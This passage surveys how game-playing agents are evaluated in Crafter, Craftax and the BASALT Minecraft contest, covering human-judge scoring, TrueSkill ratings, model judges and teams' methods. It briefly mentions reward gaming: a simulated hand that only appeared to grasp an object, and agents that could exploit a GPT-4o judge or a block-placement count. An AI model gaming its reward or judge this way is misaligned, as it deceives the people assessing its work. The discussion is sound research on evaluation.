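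Matthews and colleagues also built a harder game, Craftax, with nine floors, 65 achievements, and potions whose effects change every episode. At first they gave one point per achievement. Although every goal in Craftax is on a checklist, this reward led agents to avoid most of the game, because they usually died soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out. The designers therefore raised the reward for harder achievements to as much as eight points.

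Matthews and colleagues then tried adding three kinds of curiosity bonus to the reward. None raised the total reward over a billion steps, and one lowered it considerably. They suspect that the achievements already gave the agents enough to learn from, and that the bonuses distracted the agents.

### Have agents overtaken people?

By some measures they have. The human return of 14.3 is 65% of the 22 available points, and several world-model agents have now passed it:

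| Player | Practice steps | Return, as % of maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 65.0% | 50.5% |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 53.2% | 14.5% |
| Dedieu and colleagues | 1 million | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 million | 72.5% | 35.6% |
| Burchi and Timofte | 10 million | 76% | 58.1% |

*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presented the first agent to beat the human return within a million steps. The agent learned from both real play and its world model's predictions, but used the predictions only after the model had trained on enough of the game. Without that delay, the return fell from 67% to 34%. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this result by addressing a common fault in world models, where objects vanish or turn into other objects in the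 predicted frames. Its method copies parts of the previous frame where it can, instead of generating everything again.

Both agents still score well below humans. The formula lowers their scores for achievements they rarely complete, and the scores also include their early training, which the return leaves out.

The agent in Burchi and Timofte's *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) passed the human score after ten times the usual amount of training. Its success rates were measured after training, so early failures didn't count. Burchi and Timofte designed its world model to keep small details such as diamonds and arrows, which DreamerV3's often lost when it compressed the picture. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 41.5% of episodes, compared with 26% for human experts. But it found a diamond in only 0.5% and ate a plant in 0.1%, far below the experts'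 12% and 8%.

Some of its lead comes from easy achievements. It planted a sapling in 99.9% of episodes and made a wooden sword in 98.8%, compared with 24% and 45% for the experts. People who can mine iron can surely plant a sapling, so the experts probably weren't trying to unlock every achievement in each game.

Researchers also test language models in Crafter, usually by replacing the picture with text. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, a 2025 paper, the model reads its health and inventory, then a list of what is nearby, such as water two steps to the west. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, also includes a text version. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, a model's result in Crafter is the percentage of milestones it reaches. This is an ordinary average, which would give agents A and B 50%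 each, so these results aren't comparable to Hafner's scores.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 200 practice episodes and several ways of learning from them, including writing small programs to reuse later. With every method, the model unlocked less than 30% of the achievements. *Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) trained two much smaller models on the game itself, and they did better, averaging 8.4 and 11.3 of the 22 achievements in new worlds. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and their practice and rules differ too much from those of the world-model agents for a direct comparison.

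### What the simplification removes

Crafter's agents look straight down on a grid, so they don't have to turn a camera or learn to see in three dimensions. Dedieu and colleagues raised their agent's return by dividing each image into 81 squares that line up with the game's cells. Minecraft's first-person images don't divide into cells this way. Matthews and colleagues consider pixels a distraction from exploration and memory, and their main benchmarks give the agent the map as symbols.

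Agents do some building in Crafter. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, the agent dug tunnels, bridged lakes, and closed itself into caves with stones at night. Nobody had asked for these structures, but they helped it survive and earn reward. No achievement in Crafter depends on how a structure looks.

A program can check whether each goal has been met. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, a 2026 paper, extends the list well beyond 22, with goals such as holding three pieces of wood or having grass on the left. After a billion steps, its agent succeeded nearly every time on the simple goals, made a stone pickaxe in 91% of attempts when that was the goal, and never made an iron one. A longer list tests whether an agent can pursue many different goals, but not whether it can work out what a person wants.

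If researchers asked people to judge the shelters that agents build in Crafter, the judges wouldn't have much to disagree about, because an agent can place only stones, tables, furnaces and plants, all on one level.

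## How can an agent be scored on building a house when there is no reward function?

The BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) uses human judges to compare agents' attempts. Two agents attempt the same task in the same Minecraft world, a judge watches both videos and picks the better attempt, and a rating system turns thousands of these choices into scores. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the first contest in 2021 with partners including OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and AIcrowd, which hosted it online. A second contest in 2022 kept the same four tasks.

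### Four tasks and very few rules

Entrants received a short description of each task in English and no reward function. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the 2022 wording, and some of it is hard to turn into a formula:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Wording that is hard to formalise | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down to one, and stop there | "inside" | 3 minutes |
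| MakeWaterfall | Make a waterfall in the mountains and take a picture of it | "beautiful", "scenic" | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, with a gate | "easily" (of using the gate), "harm the village" | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house and show it from all sides | "in the style of the village", "appropriate location" | 12 minutes |

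Parts of these tasks would be easy to score automatically. A program that could read the game's internal state could count the animals in the pen and check that they were all sheep. Harm to the village is more difficult to score. The organisers give examples, such as attacking villagers, damaging farms or taking animals from existing pens, but they don't list everything that most judges would presumably object to, such as bricking up a villager's front door. For the house, the organisers preferred "slight deviations" from the existing buildings to an exact copy, but a program that measured similarity would give the copy full marks.

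Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, call their rules "no-holds-barred", because the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems. Entrants could program behaviour by hand, collect their own human feedback or ignore the recordings that came with the contest. Apart from the ban on reading the game's internal state, the main limits were four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to train agents for all four tasks together, according to AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*. The organisers planned to retrain the leading agents to check for cheating, so any feedback had to come through an interface that a contractor could learn in half an hour.

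The diamond contests had needed detailed rules against hand-coding. In BASALT any way of building a good house counted as progress, and Shah and colleagues say that entrants asked hardly any questions about the rules. But the open rules also let a team do well without much learning from people, the subject the contest was meant to promote. The organisers kept the rules open and gave separate prizes for research ideas.

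### From pairs of videos to ratings

Scoring works as follows:

1. The organisers run each agent in several test worlds and record videos.
2. They choose two agents, one task and one seed, so that both videos start in the same place.
3. A judge reads the task description and watches the two videos.
4. The judge picks the better attempt or declares a draw.
5. The rating system updates both agents' ratings, and the organisers choose the next pair to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

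Judges could instead watch and mark one agent at a time. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), who present data from the contest in *BEDD*, object that it is unclear what mark a half-finished task deserves, or how to keep marks consistent between agents. Judges can more easily say which of two half-finished pens is better.

The rating system is TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for video-game players. It represents what it knows about an agent's skill as a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the current estimate, and s is the uncertainty, which shrinks as results come in. An agent also does better in some videos than in others, and β measures this variation. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

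P(A beats B) = Φ[(m_A − m_B) / √(2β² + s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is less than z.

Suppose A has a mean of 27 and B a mean of 25. Let s be 0.7 for both, which was typical at the end of the 2021 contest, and let β be 25/6, TrueSkill's usual setting. The square root is about 5.98, so A's probability of winning is Φ(2/5.98) = Φ(0.33), or about 63%. If the means differed by only 0.1, A would win about 51% of the time.

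A result changes an uncertain rating more than a settled one. A new agent normally starts with a mean of m = 25 and an uncertainty of s = 25/3. If it beats an established agent with m = 25 and s = 0.7, its mean rises by about 5.4 points and its uncertainty falls from 8.3 to 6.3. The established agent's mean falls by only 0.04 points. Under Elo, the older system from chess, the loser loses as many points as the winner gains, and the ratings include no estimate of uncertainty.

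### Why does the formula need a floor?

Each agent has a separate rating for each task, and the organisers need one overall score. They first planned to rescale the ratings on each task to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average the four results, so that no single task would dominate. In the contest itself they used

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where x is the agent's TrueSkill mean for the task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entrants' values of x. The denominator can't fall below 1. Shah and colleagues explain that if all the agents behave alike on a task, σ will be tiny, and dividing by it would turn tiny differences into large ones.

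This would have happened with the house in 2021, when no team made much progress. The published scores imply that σ was only about 0.09. The best and worst agents were 0.3 TrueSkill points apart, while the uncertainty in a single agent's rating was around 0.7. With the usual β, the formula above gives the best agent a 52% chance of beating the worst.

KAIROS, which won the contest, scored −0.06 on the house, and mina, which came fourth, scored 0.18. Dividing by σ instead of 1 would have made these scores about −0.7 and 2.0. Removing the minimum divisor of 1 from all four tasks would have dropped KAIROS from first place to fourth, mostly because of differences on the house that were probably noise.

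The floor has a drawback, though, because a task on which everyone does about equally badly hardly affects the result. In 2021 the house, which the organisers had meant to be the hardest task, contributed at most 0.05 to any team's overall score, while the waterfall contributed 0.70 to the winner's.

### How reliable are the scores?

Human judgments are noisy when agents perform similarly. The top three teams in 2021 had overall scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues concede that repeating the evaluation might change their order. With an error of 0.7 on each of four tasks, the average has an error of about 0.35 if the errors are independent, which is much larger than the gaps between the three teams. Their lead over the other teams is more convincing, because the next team scored 0.05.

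Judges in 2021 called 80% of the comparisons draws. In 2022 the share fell to 28% for the cave and 44% for the pen and the house. Milani and colleagues think this may be partly because the organisers had switched from a small group of contractors to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The agents had also improved. The organisers collected extra comparisons for the house and the pen to make up for the draws.

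The organisers also tried to screen out careless judges. Workers needed a good record on the site and had to pass a quiz with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. They also had to justify every choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers removed 417 poor answers, including duplicates and irrelevant text, and found the justifications very helpful for spotting them.

All this takes time and money. In 2021 the organisers needed thousands of comparisons and could announce the winners only about a week before the conference session. They recommend allowing three months. The 2022 evaluation cost $14,849 for 3,049 valid comparisons, nearly $5 each. Few research groups could pay that to test every small change to an agent.

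During the 2021 contest, entrants had to rely on a public leaderboard based on votes from visitors and other entrants. The leaderboard received too few votes to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. A team that trusted it could have kept changes that made its agent worse. Paid contractors did the final scoring, partly to prevent sabotage. Shah and colleagues advise future organisers to make such a leaderboard accurate or do without one.

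The ratings also measure an agent only relative to the others in its group, so a score of 0.7 in 2022 could represent better or worse play than 0.7 in 2021.

Judges may also care about the wrong things, such as a handsome roof on a house that blocks the village path. Shah and colleagues argue in their proposal that this isn't a major problem for a contest, because entrants should be trying to satisfy the judges, whatever the organisers might prefer. This is fair to the entrants, who all face the same judges, but it means that the score measures approval. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would have done well in such a contest. The organisers accept that a real application would also need evidence that the judges' approval matches real-world value.

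### What does the BEDD dataset add?

BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, makes the recordings and judgments from the 2022 contest available to other researchers. The recordings are 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with 26 million image-action pairs from 361 hours of play. The judgments consist of the 3,049 comparisons.

Milani and colleagues count 95% of the recorded attempts as successes, meaning that the player ended the attempt instead of dying or running out of time. This doesn't show that the house was any good. In one cave recording, the player quit within two seconds, probably by mistake. In 67 others, the player found a cave but went on to explore more. Such recordings are rare, but anyone cloning the players' behaviour should remove or check them first.

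The comparisons include much more than an overall winner. For the house, judges also answered these questions:

- Did either player harm the village?
- Who chose the better location?
- Whose structure seemed most like a house?
- Who was better at removing unnecessary blocks, or at not placing them?
- Who made better use of the types of block found in the village?
- Whose house better matched the village's style?
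- Whose house looked better?
- Who seemed more human-like?

The questionnaire leaves the meaning of "house", "style" and "harm" to the judge. Across the four tasks, it produced 27,905 separate answers.

The separate answers can reveal weaknesses that an overall verdict hides. The agent that won in 2022 made waterfalls nearly as often as people did, but judges rated it well below people on its choice of location and its photographs. A program that only checked for a waterfall would have missed this. The answers also help check the judges. An agent that acts at random should do badly on every question except the one about harm, because it rarely does enough to damage anything. An agent could even get a perfect record on harm by standing still, so avoiding harm can't be the whole goal.

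BEDD partly solves the problem that an agent's score depends on which other agents it is compared with. It includes videos of 17 agents, among them a random agent, a behavioural cloning baseline and two expert human players. Researchers can compare a new agent with these videos, so they need to pay only for comparisons that involve the new agent. The human players scored 2.43 and 2.17 overall, and the best program scored 0.73. Both humans co-wrote the paper, so they knew better than most players what the tasks required.

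Milani and colleagues also looked for rough measures of progress that don't need a judge. People building a house right-click to place blocks about 180 times on average, so an agent that never right-clicks probably hasn't built anything. They warn against training an agent to maximise such a count, because the count would be easy to exploit.

They hope researchers will use the comparisons to build automatic judges, which could give quick feedback during development. They still want people to do the final scoring.

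### Can a model judge the videos?

In 2021 the BASALT organisers thought any alternative to human judges would probably need some formal specification. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have weakened that argument because they can recognise many houses without being given a definition of one.

*MCU*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, uses such a model to score agents. It has 3,452 basic tasks, from mining stone to decorating a cave, which researchers can combine into longer ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o first uses the task's name to write scoring criteria under six headings: task progress, action control, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then receives every 30th frame of the video, or one every 1.5 seconds of play. Under each heading, it lists what the frames show and gives a score from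 0 to 1.

GPT-4o's instructions include sample criteria for building a house. The criteria for task progress are whether the agent has built four walls, a roof and a door. A windowless dirt box could satisfy conditions close to these. Under the instructions, GPT-4o should count unusual rooms and furniture as creativity and ignore artistic qualities when it scores progress. The sample criteria also omit the surrounding village, which is part of the BASALT task. A model could write better criteria if given a fuller task description, but someone would still have to check that they covered what people wanted.

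*MCU* tested its judge, GPT-4o, against 20 expert players, who assessed videos of people and agents on 60 tasks. It reports 91.5% agreement with people, which is an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses) averaged across the six headings. The score covers only the 236 pairs in which the human judge picked a winner. It leaves out pairs judged equally good or equally bad, which are likely to include the closest calls. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o can usually recognise a clear winner, but not how well it separates similar agents.

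For task progress alone, the average was 84%, and it varied a lot between types of task:

| Type of task | Agreement on task progress (F1) |
|---|---|
| Survival | 100% |
| Exploration | 100% |
| Building | 85% |
| Mining | 73% |
| Crafting | 62% |

With fewer than 50 pairs per type on average, a few different votes could change these figures noticeably. Still, crafting was clearly a weakness, while MiniCPM, a small open model, reached 80% on it. The team says that crafting requires close attention to small details. The sampling may also contribute, because an agent can pick up a finished item between two sampled frames. MineCLIP, an earlier network trained on Minecraft videos, averaged only 35% over the five types.

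The team also compared GPT-4o's scores for single videos with 227 human ratings. The scores correlated at 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores from two people rating the same video correlated at 0.83 and 0.69. This comparison is better evidence for the automatic judge than the headline figure, because it shows that people disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with the model. The lower correlations for creativity also mean that it is hard to score reliably, whether the judge is a person or a model.

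On a sample of 30 videos, the model was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than people, which makes it practical to test agents on far more tasks and conditions. GROOT, an agent that imitates a reference video, scored 0.85 at sleeping in a bed placed in front of it on open ground. It scored 0.50 when the bed was inside a house, where it sometimes opened a chest or walked out instead. STEVE-1, an agent that follows written instructions, averaged 38% for progress on tasks that a program could check and 23% on creative ones.

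The *MCU* software also lets researchers use the judge's scores as a training reward, which is riskier than using them to compare finished agents. Training would reinforce any behaviour that raised GPT-4o's score, including behaviour that only looked right in the sampled frames. The agreement tests can't show how reliable the scores would be under such training, because they used videos from people and from agents that weren't trained on this judge's scores. The tests also used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Later models may judge more accurately, but an agent could still learn to exploit their mistakes.

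Some researchers have gone back to rules. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes its basic tasks from *MCU* but replaces the judge with programs that read the game's state. A program might check whether the agent is holding enough of an item, has entered a certain area, or has left the right number of objects there. Language models write these checks, and people then review each complete task. The reviewers rejected 226 of 1,039 tasks, some because the checks didn't match the goal. Rules like these suit *MINEEXPLORER* because it tests whether an agent can explore and work out the steps it needs. They would be less useful for the decorated cave, where a program can count the torches but can't judge whether they look good.

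## Which methods worked on the BASALT tasks?

Hand-written steps have worked best so far. The winners of both BASALT contests used machine learning for navigation and recognising scenery, but wrote most of the building steps by hand. In 2026 an agent trained on video found caves nearly as often as people and made some waterfalls. In the same test, no learned agent completed the animal pen or house task.

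### The 2021 leaderboard

Ten teams entered all four tasks in 2021. Shah and colleagues say that only about five teams used a method of their own, while the others modified the behavioural cloning baseline that the organisers supplied. These are the scores of the top four teams and the baseline, where zero is the average for all entries:

| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Cloning baseline |
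|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won entirely because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian, 0.69 for NotYourRL and 0.30 for mina, and it was no better than the baseline at finding caves.

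Nobody made real progress on the house-building task, where all scores were between −0.12 and 0.18. Finding a cave was supposed to be easy, but even on that task the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

### KAIROS: learned walking, scripted building

KAIROS was a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, explain that they first tried behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Neither worked well with 40 to 80 demonstrations per task and four days of computing. They then split each task into steps and wrote a state machine, a program that moves from one step to the next when certain conditions hold. For the waterfall, it worked like this:

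1. A cloned policy walks the agent up a mountain. It learned from the organisers' demonstrations, after the team had removed every action except movement.
2. A second network, the scene classifier, looks at each image and reports when the agent has reached a good spot.
3. A script pours the water and moves the agent to where it will take the picture.
4. The script throws the snowball to take the picture, which ends the attempt.

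The team labelled 81,888 images to train the classifier. It recognised 12 kinds of scene, such as the inside of a cave, a group of animals or a good view of a waterfall. More than half the labels were "none", and only 1.3% were for the inside of a cave, so the team sampled the rarer scenes more often during training.

The rules didn't let agents read their position from the game, so KAIROS estimated it by adding up the agent's movements. A walking player covers about 0.216 blocks per tick, so after 100 ticks of walking north, the program placed the agent 21.6 blocks further north on its map. It used this map to return to animals it had seen earlier. If the agent walked into a wall, however, the program kept updating its estimated position as if nothing were in the way.

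For the house, the agent looked for open ground and then repeated a sequence of actions that human demonstrators had taken.

Goecks and colleagues also tested how much the learned walking contributed. They built a version that explored by random movement but kept the classifier and scripts. Seven judges made 268 comparisons between this version, the full KAIROS agent, a cloned policy and recordings of people. The TrueSkill ratings for completing the task were:

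| Task | Cloning only | Scripts with random walking | Full KAIROS agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |

The scripts helped most on the waterfall task, where pouring water is a short, fixed procedure. They made no difference on the cave task, which is almost entirely exploring and recognising caves. KAIROS scored higher than people on the waterfall task, but its lead was only about as large as the uncertainty, and some of the people in the recordings had not completed the task. On the house task, random walking did slightly better than learned walking, which may also be chance.

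KAIROS also won the contest's prize for the most human-like agent. In the team's own test, judges found the agent more human-like than the policy that only imitated people. Goecks and colleagues attributed this to the agent's script for getting out of water, which the imitation policy lacked.

### Obsidian: working backwards from demonstrations

Obsidian used inverse Q-learning, which its developers call IQ-Learn. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the values Q(s, a) from rewards. Inverse Q-learning has no rewards to start with, so it looks for values that would make the demonstrators' actions sensible. These values also give the agent a policy:

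π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all available actions b, so actions with higher values are more likely. The same values imply a reward for each action:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

V(s′) is the value of the next situation, discounted by γ. Training raises the implied reward for what people did, while keeping the values of situations low in general so that the agent can't assign high values to everything.

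Behavioural cloning trains an agent to predict which keys a person pressed in a given situation, but doesn't account for what happens next. A small mistake can therefore take the agent somewhere that no demonstrator went, where it has little to copy. Inverse Q-learning ties the value of each action to the situation that follows, so the agent can learn to prefer actions that lead back to situations in the demonstrations. In Obsidian's version, the agent also practised in the game during training, so it encountered the results of its own mistakes. This version was simpler to train than GAIL because it didn't need a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's.

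Obsidian's performance was due only partly to its algorithm. The team also gave its network a memory, which helped the agent swim, since swimming requires repeating one action for many ticks. Memory also helped the agent stay near a waterfall it had just made and end the attempt there instead of wandering off. Because the agent tended to end attempts too early, the team let it do so only when its confidence was high enough.

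Obsidian used nearly the same method for all four tasks, without extra labels or scripts for particular steps. Its scores of about 1 on the cave and pen tasks are the best evidence from 2021 that an agent could learn these tasks from demonstrations. It scored 0.15 on the house task.

### Why didn't NotYourRL's reward model help?

NotYourRL planned to learn a reward model from comparisons between short clips of play. If R(A) is the reward that the model predicts for clip A, the model estimates the probability that someone would prefer A to B as

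P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. The team didn't have time to collect preferences from people, so a program produced them using three rules:

- A clip of a human demonstrator beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of a policy acting at random.
- A clip from later in an attempt beats an earlier one, since people usually achieve most towards the end.

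NotYourRL's reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but the agent's behaviour didn't visibly improve when it trained on the model's rewards. The team dropped the reward model and submitted a network trained by imitation, which came third. The organisers still gave the team the prize for the most creative research.

The team suspected that the preferred clips were easy to tell apart from the others but contained too little information about the task. The labelling rules make this likely, because none of them compares a good house with a bad one. For example, a network could identify many of the human clips from their smooth camera movements without learning to recognise what the person was building.

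Improving the agent also required judging which of its own attempts were better. The rules ranked two clips of the agent only by time, which makes sense for a demonstrator who is steadily completing the task, but not for an agent that may be making no progress. The 80% accuracy showed that the model had learned the rules, but the rules were a poor substitute for human judgment.

This result therefore provides little evidence about learning from real human comparisons. The rules allowed live feedback during training, but none of the top teams used any. People had produced KAIROS's image labels and the organisers' demonstrations before training began.

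### What changed in 2022?

The 2022 contest made the controls harder but gave entrants much more help. Agents now used a keyboard and mouse as people do, including in the crafting menus. The organisers supplied OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) models, which could already walk around, and far more demonstrations, ranging from 778 for the house task to 5,466 for the cave task. They hoped teams would use human feedback to adapt the models to the four tasks.

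Milani and colleagues report these results, including the scores of two expert players:

| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | Image recognition and scripts | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from similar recordings | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Cloning with hand-written triggers | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
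| Baseline | VPT further trained by cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Inverse Q-learning and preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Reward model from preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Human 1 | – | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Human 2 | – | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

GoUp came from NetEase, whose agent had won the intro track of the 2021 diamond contest. It worked much like KAIROS from the year before. A VPT model trained on the cave demonstrations moved the agent around until image-recognition networks, trained on about 26,000 images the team had labelled, detected a cave, an animal, a mountain top or some flat ground. Scripts then carried out the rest of the task.

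The house needed the most scripting. When a network classified the ground as flat, a script tested this by having the agent take a few actions and checking how the image changed. If the ground was uneven, the agent removed or added blocks, and moved on if that failed. Separate scripts then built the pillars, walls and doors. The program kept the agent facing the right way with the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image.

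GoUp scored 1.11 on the house task, far above UniTeam's 0.04, the next best among the leading teams, but only about half the human scores. The animal pen now had the widest gap between programs and people. A script can build the fence, but the agent also has to find two wandering animals of the same kind and lead them in. GoUp scored lower than UniTeam on the cave task. Milani and colleagues suggest in the BEDD paper that GoUp's agent went to sensible places but had trouble recognising caves.

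UniTeam trained no new policy. It used a VPT network to turn each moment of the demonstrations into a list of numbers, and did the same for what the agent was currently seeing. If z is the agent's list and z′ is one from a demonstration, the distance between them is

d = Σᵢ |zᵢ − z′ᵢ|

The agent found the demonstration closest to its current situation and copied the player's actions. It searched again when the two situations drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps. This gave the best cave score in the contest, but on the house it did little better than voggite. Copying a player's keypresses helps an agent cross a similar field, but is much less useful when the agent's half-built wall is in a different place from the player's.

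voggite trained a small policy on top of VPT and gave more weight to rare but important actions. It also wrote rules for what should follow some of them. After pouring the water, for instance, the agent should start climbing down to take the picture.

The two preference-learning teams in the table followed the organisers' intentions more closely. KAIROS abandoned its scripts and combined inverse Q-learning with a reward model trained on people's choices between videos of the agent. KABasalt also built a reward model from preferences. Both won research prizes but scored slightly below the baseline. The differences are too small to show that learning from preferences hurt performance, but it didn't produce a winning agent. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing software for learning from feedback.

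### Later attempts

UniTeam's members tested their method again in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024), using only 100 of the cave recordings and running each agent three times in 20 worlds. Their agent succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 24% to 33% for VPT models trained further on the same recordings and 0% for GAIL. An automatic cave detector scored the attempts, and the agent had to stay in a cave for five seconds instead of ending the attempt itself. The test therefore measured whether an agent could reach a cave, but not whether it could detect that it had finished.

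In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues tried Mirror, their video-based agent, on all four tasks. They trained its video model further on recordings of people doing each task, without data on which keys the players pressed. They trained the network that chooses actions from scratch, with five hours of practice. The recorded players ended each attempt by pressing Escape, which the video doesn't show, so the team trained the video model to predict a grey screen at that point.

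They also ran several older agents in 11 worlds for each task:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, no recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT further trained by cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam (2022) | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (2022) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

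With 11 worlds, each attempt counts for nine percentage points, so the two versions of Mirror differed by only one success on each of the first two tasks. Mirror's lead over cloning is more convincing, since it found nine caves and the cloned policy found three. Four other Minecraft agents that follow instructions or imitate a video found between 36% and 45% of the caves and completed none of the other tasks.

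Ryu and colleagues replaced the human judges with fixed criteria. An attempt at the waterfall task counted as a success if the agent had placed the water and was facing the waterfall in the last frame. This fairly tests whether an agent can do the task at all, but it doesn't measure whether the waterfall is beautiful or the picture scenic. Mirror and GoUp tied on this measure, although GoUp's scripts sometimes left its agent frozen underwater and Mirror swam out.

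Mirror is reportedly the first known agent to complete the waterfall task using learned behaviour alone. Obsidian's agent may have already done so in 2021 with simpler controls, since Shah and colleagues describe it learning to stay by its waterfall and end the attempt.

### Where does house building stand?

The best results on the village house task still come from GoUp's 2022 scripts. They built a house in ten of the 11 worlds that Ryu and colleagues used, nearly matching people. The judges in 2022 rated GoUp's houses far below those of the human players, but this doesn't contradict the first result, because the judges also considered the style, the location and the state of the village.

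Learned agents fail much earlier than that. One problem is the length of the task. In the recordings, people took about six and a half minutes per house, compared with one minute for a cave. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis that discusses the contest, attributes VPT's failure to carry out long plans to its short memory. Each of VPT's memory layers holds the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Mirror's video model plans from the last eight seconds.

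Short memory may not be the whole explanation, because a half-built house shows what the builder has done. The agent still has to look at the house and work out what is missing, hundreds of times, without misplacing many blocks. It also has fewer examples to learn from, since there are seven times as many recordings of caves as of houses.

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models could build without the difficulty of seeing and steering. The models wrote code that placed blocks through Mineflayer, and programs checked the results. The 723 construction tasks included making a house with a certain number of bedrooms and a bridge that a boat can pass under. GPT-5-mini did best, with 39.6% of the tasks fully correct, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering got about 90% on a sample of 25 tasks. The tested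 models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores may already be out of date.

The models often left blocks floating in the air or got the shape wrong, so controlling the character isn't the only obstacle to building. But *MineCEraft* is an easier test than the village house because a program can check each requirement by counting rooms or measuring doorways, even though the instructions allow many different buildings. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a building can pass every check without being good.

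The models did best on tasks that could be solved with arithmetic. When given 56 planks to build the largest possible one-room cabin, they often calculated that a hollow cube four blocks wide uses exactly 4³ − 2³ = 56, a solution neither engineer found.

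## How did MineDojo use internet videos and text to define and reward thousands of tasks?

BASALT has only four tasks, and paying people to judge the results is expensive. In 2022, Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA and five universities released MineDojo, a platform with 3,142 tasks, about half of which have no automatic test of success. Instead of writing rewards by hand, the team proposed using a network called MineCLIP, which scores how well what the agent sees matches a written description of the task. MineCLIP learned to do this from YouTube videos in which players talk about what they are doing.

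### From harvesting wool to building a football stadium

MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite* lists these tasks:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2 | Survive with a sword and some food |
| Harvest | 895 | Obtain eight bones in a swamp |
| Technology tree | 213 | Start with nothing, then make and use a wooden sword |
| Combat | 471 | Fight a bat in a forest with leather armour |
| Creative | 1,560 | Make a football stadium |
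| Playthrough | 1 | Defeat the Ender Dragon |

The first four types are programmatic, meaning that a program can check the game's internal state for success. Fan and colleagues made most of these tasks by filling in templates. Harvesting wool, for example, has four versions, depending on whether the agent starts with shears and whether a sheep is nearby. The combat tasks vary the creature, the equipment, the terrain and the time of day. The programmatic tasks therefore cover far fewer than 1,581 separate goals, 1,581 being the number of tasks, though the variations test whether an agent can cope with new conditions.

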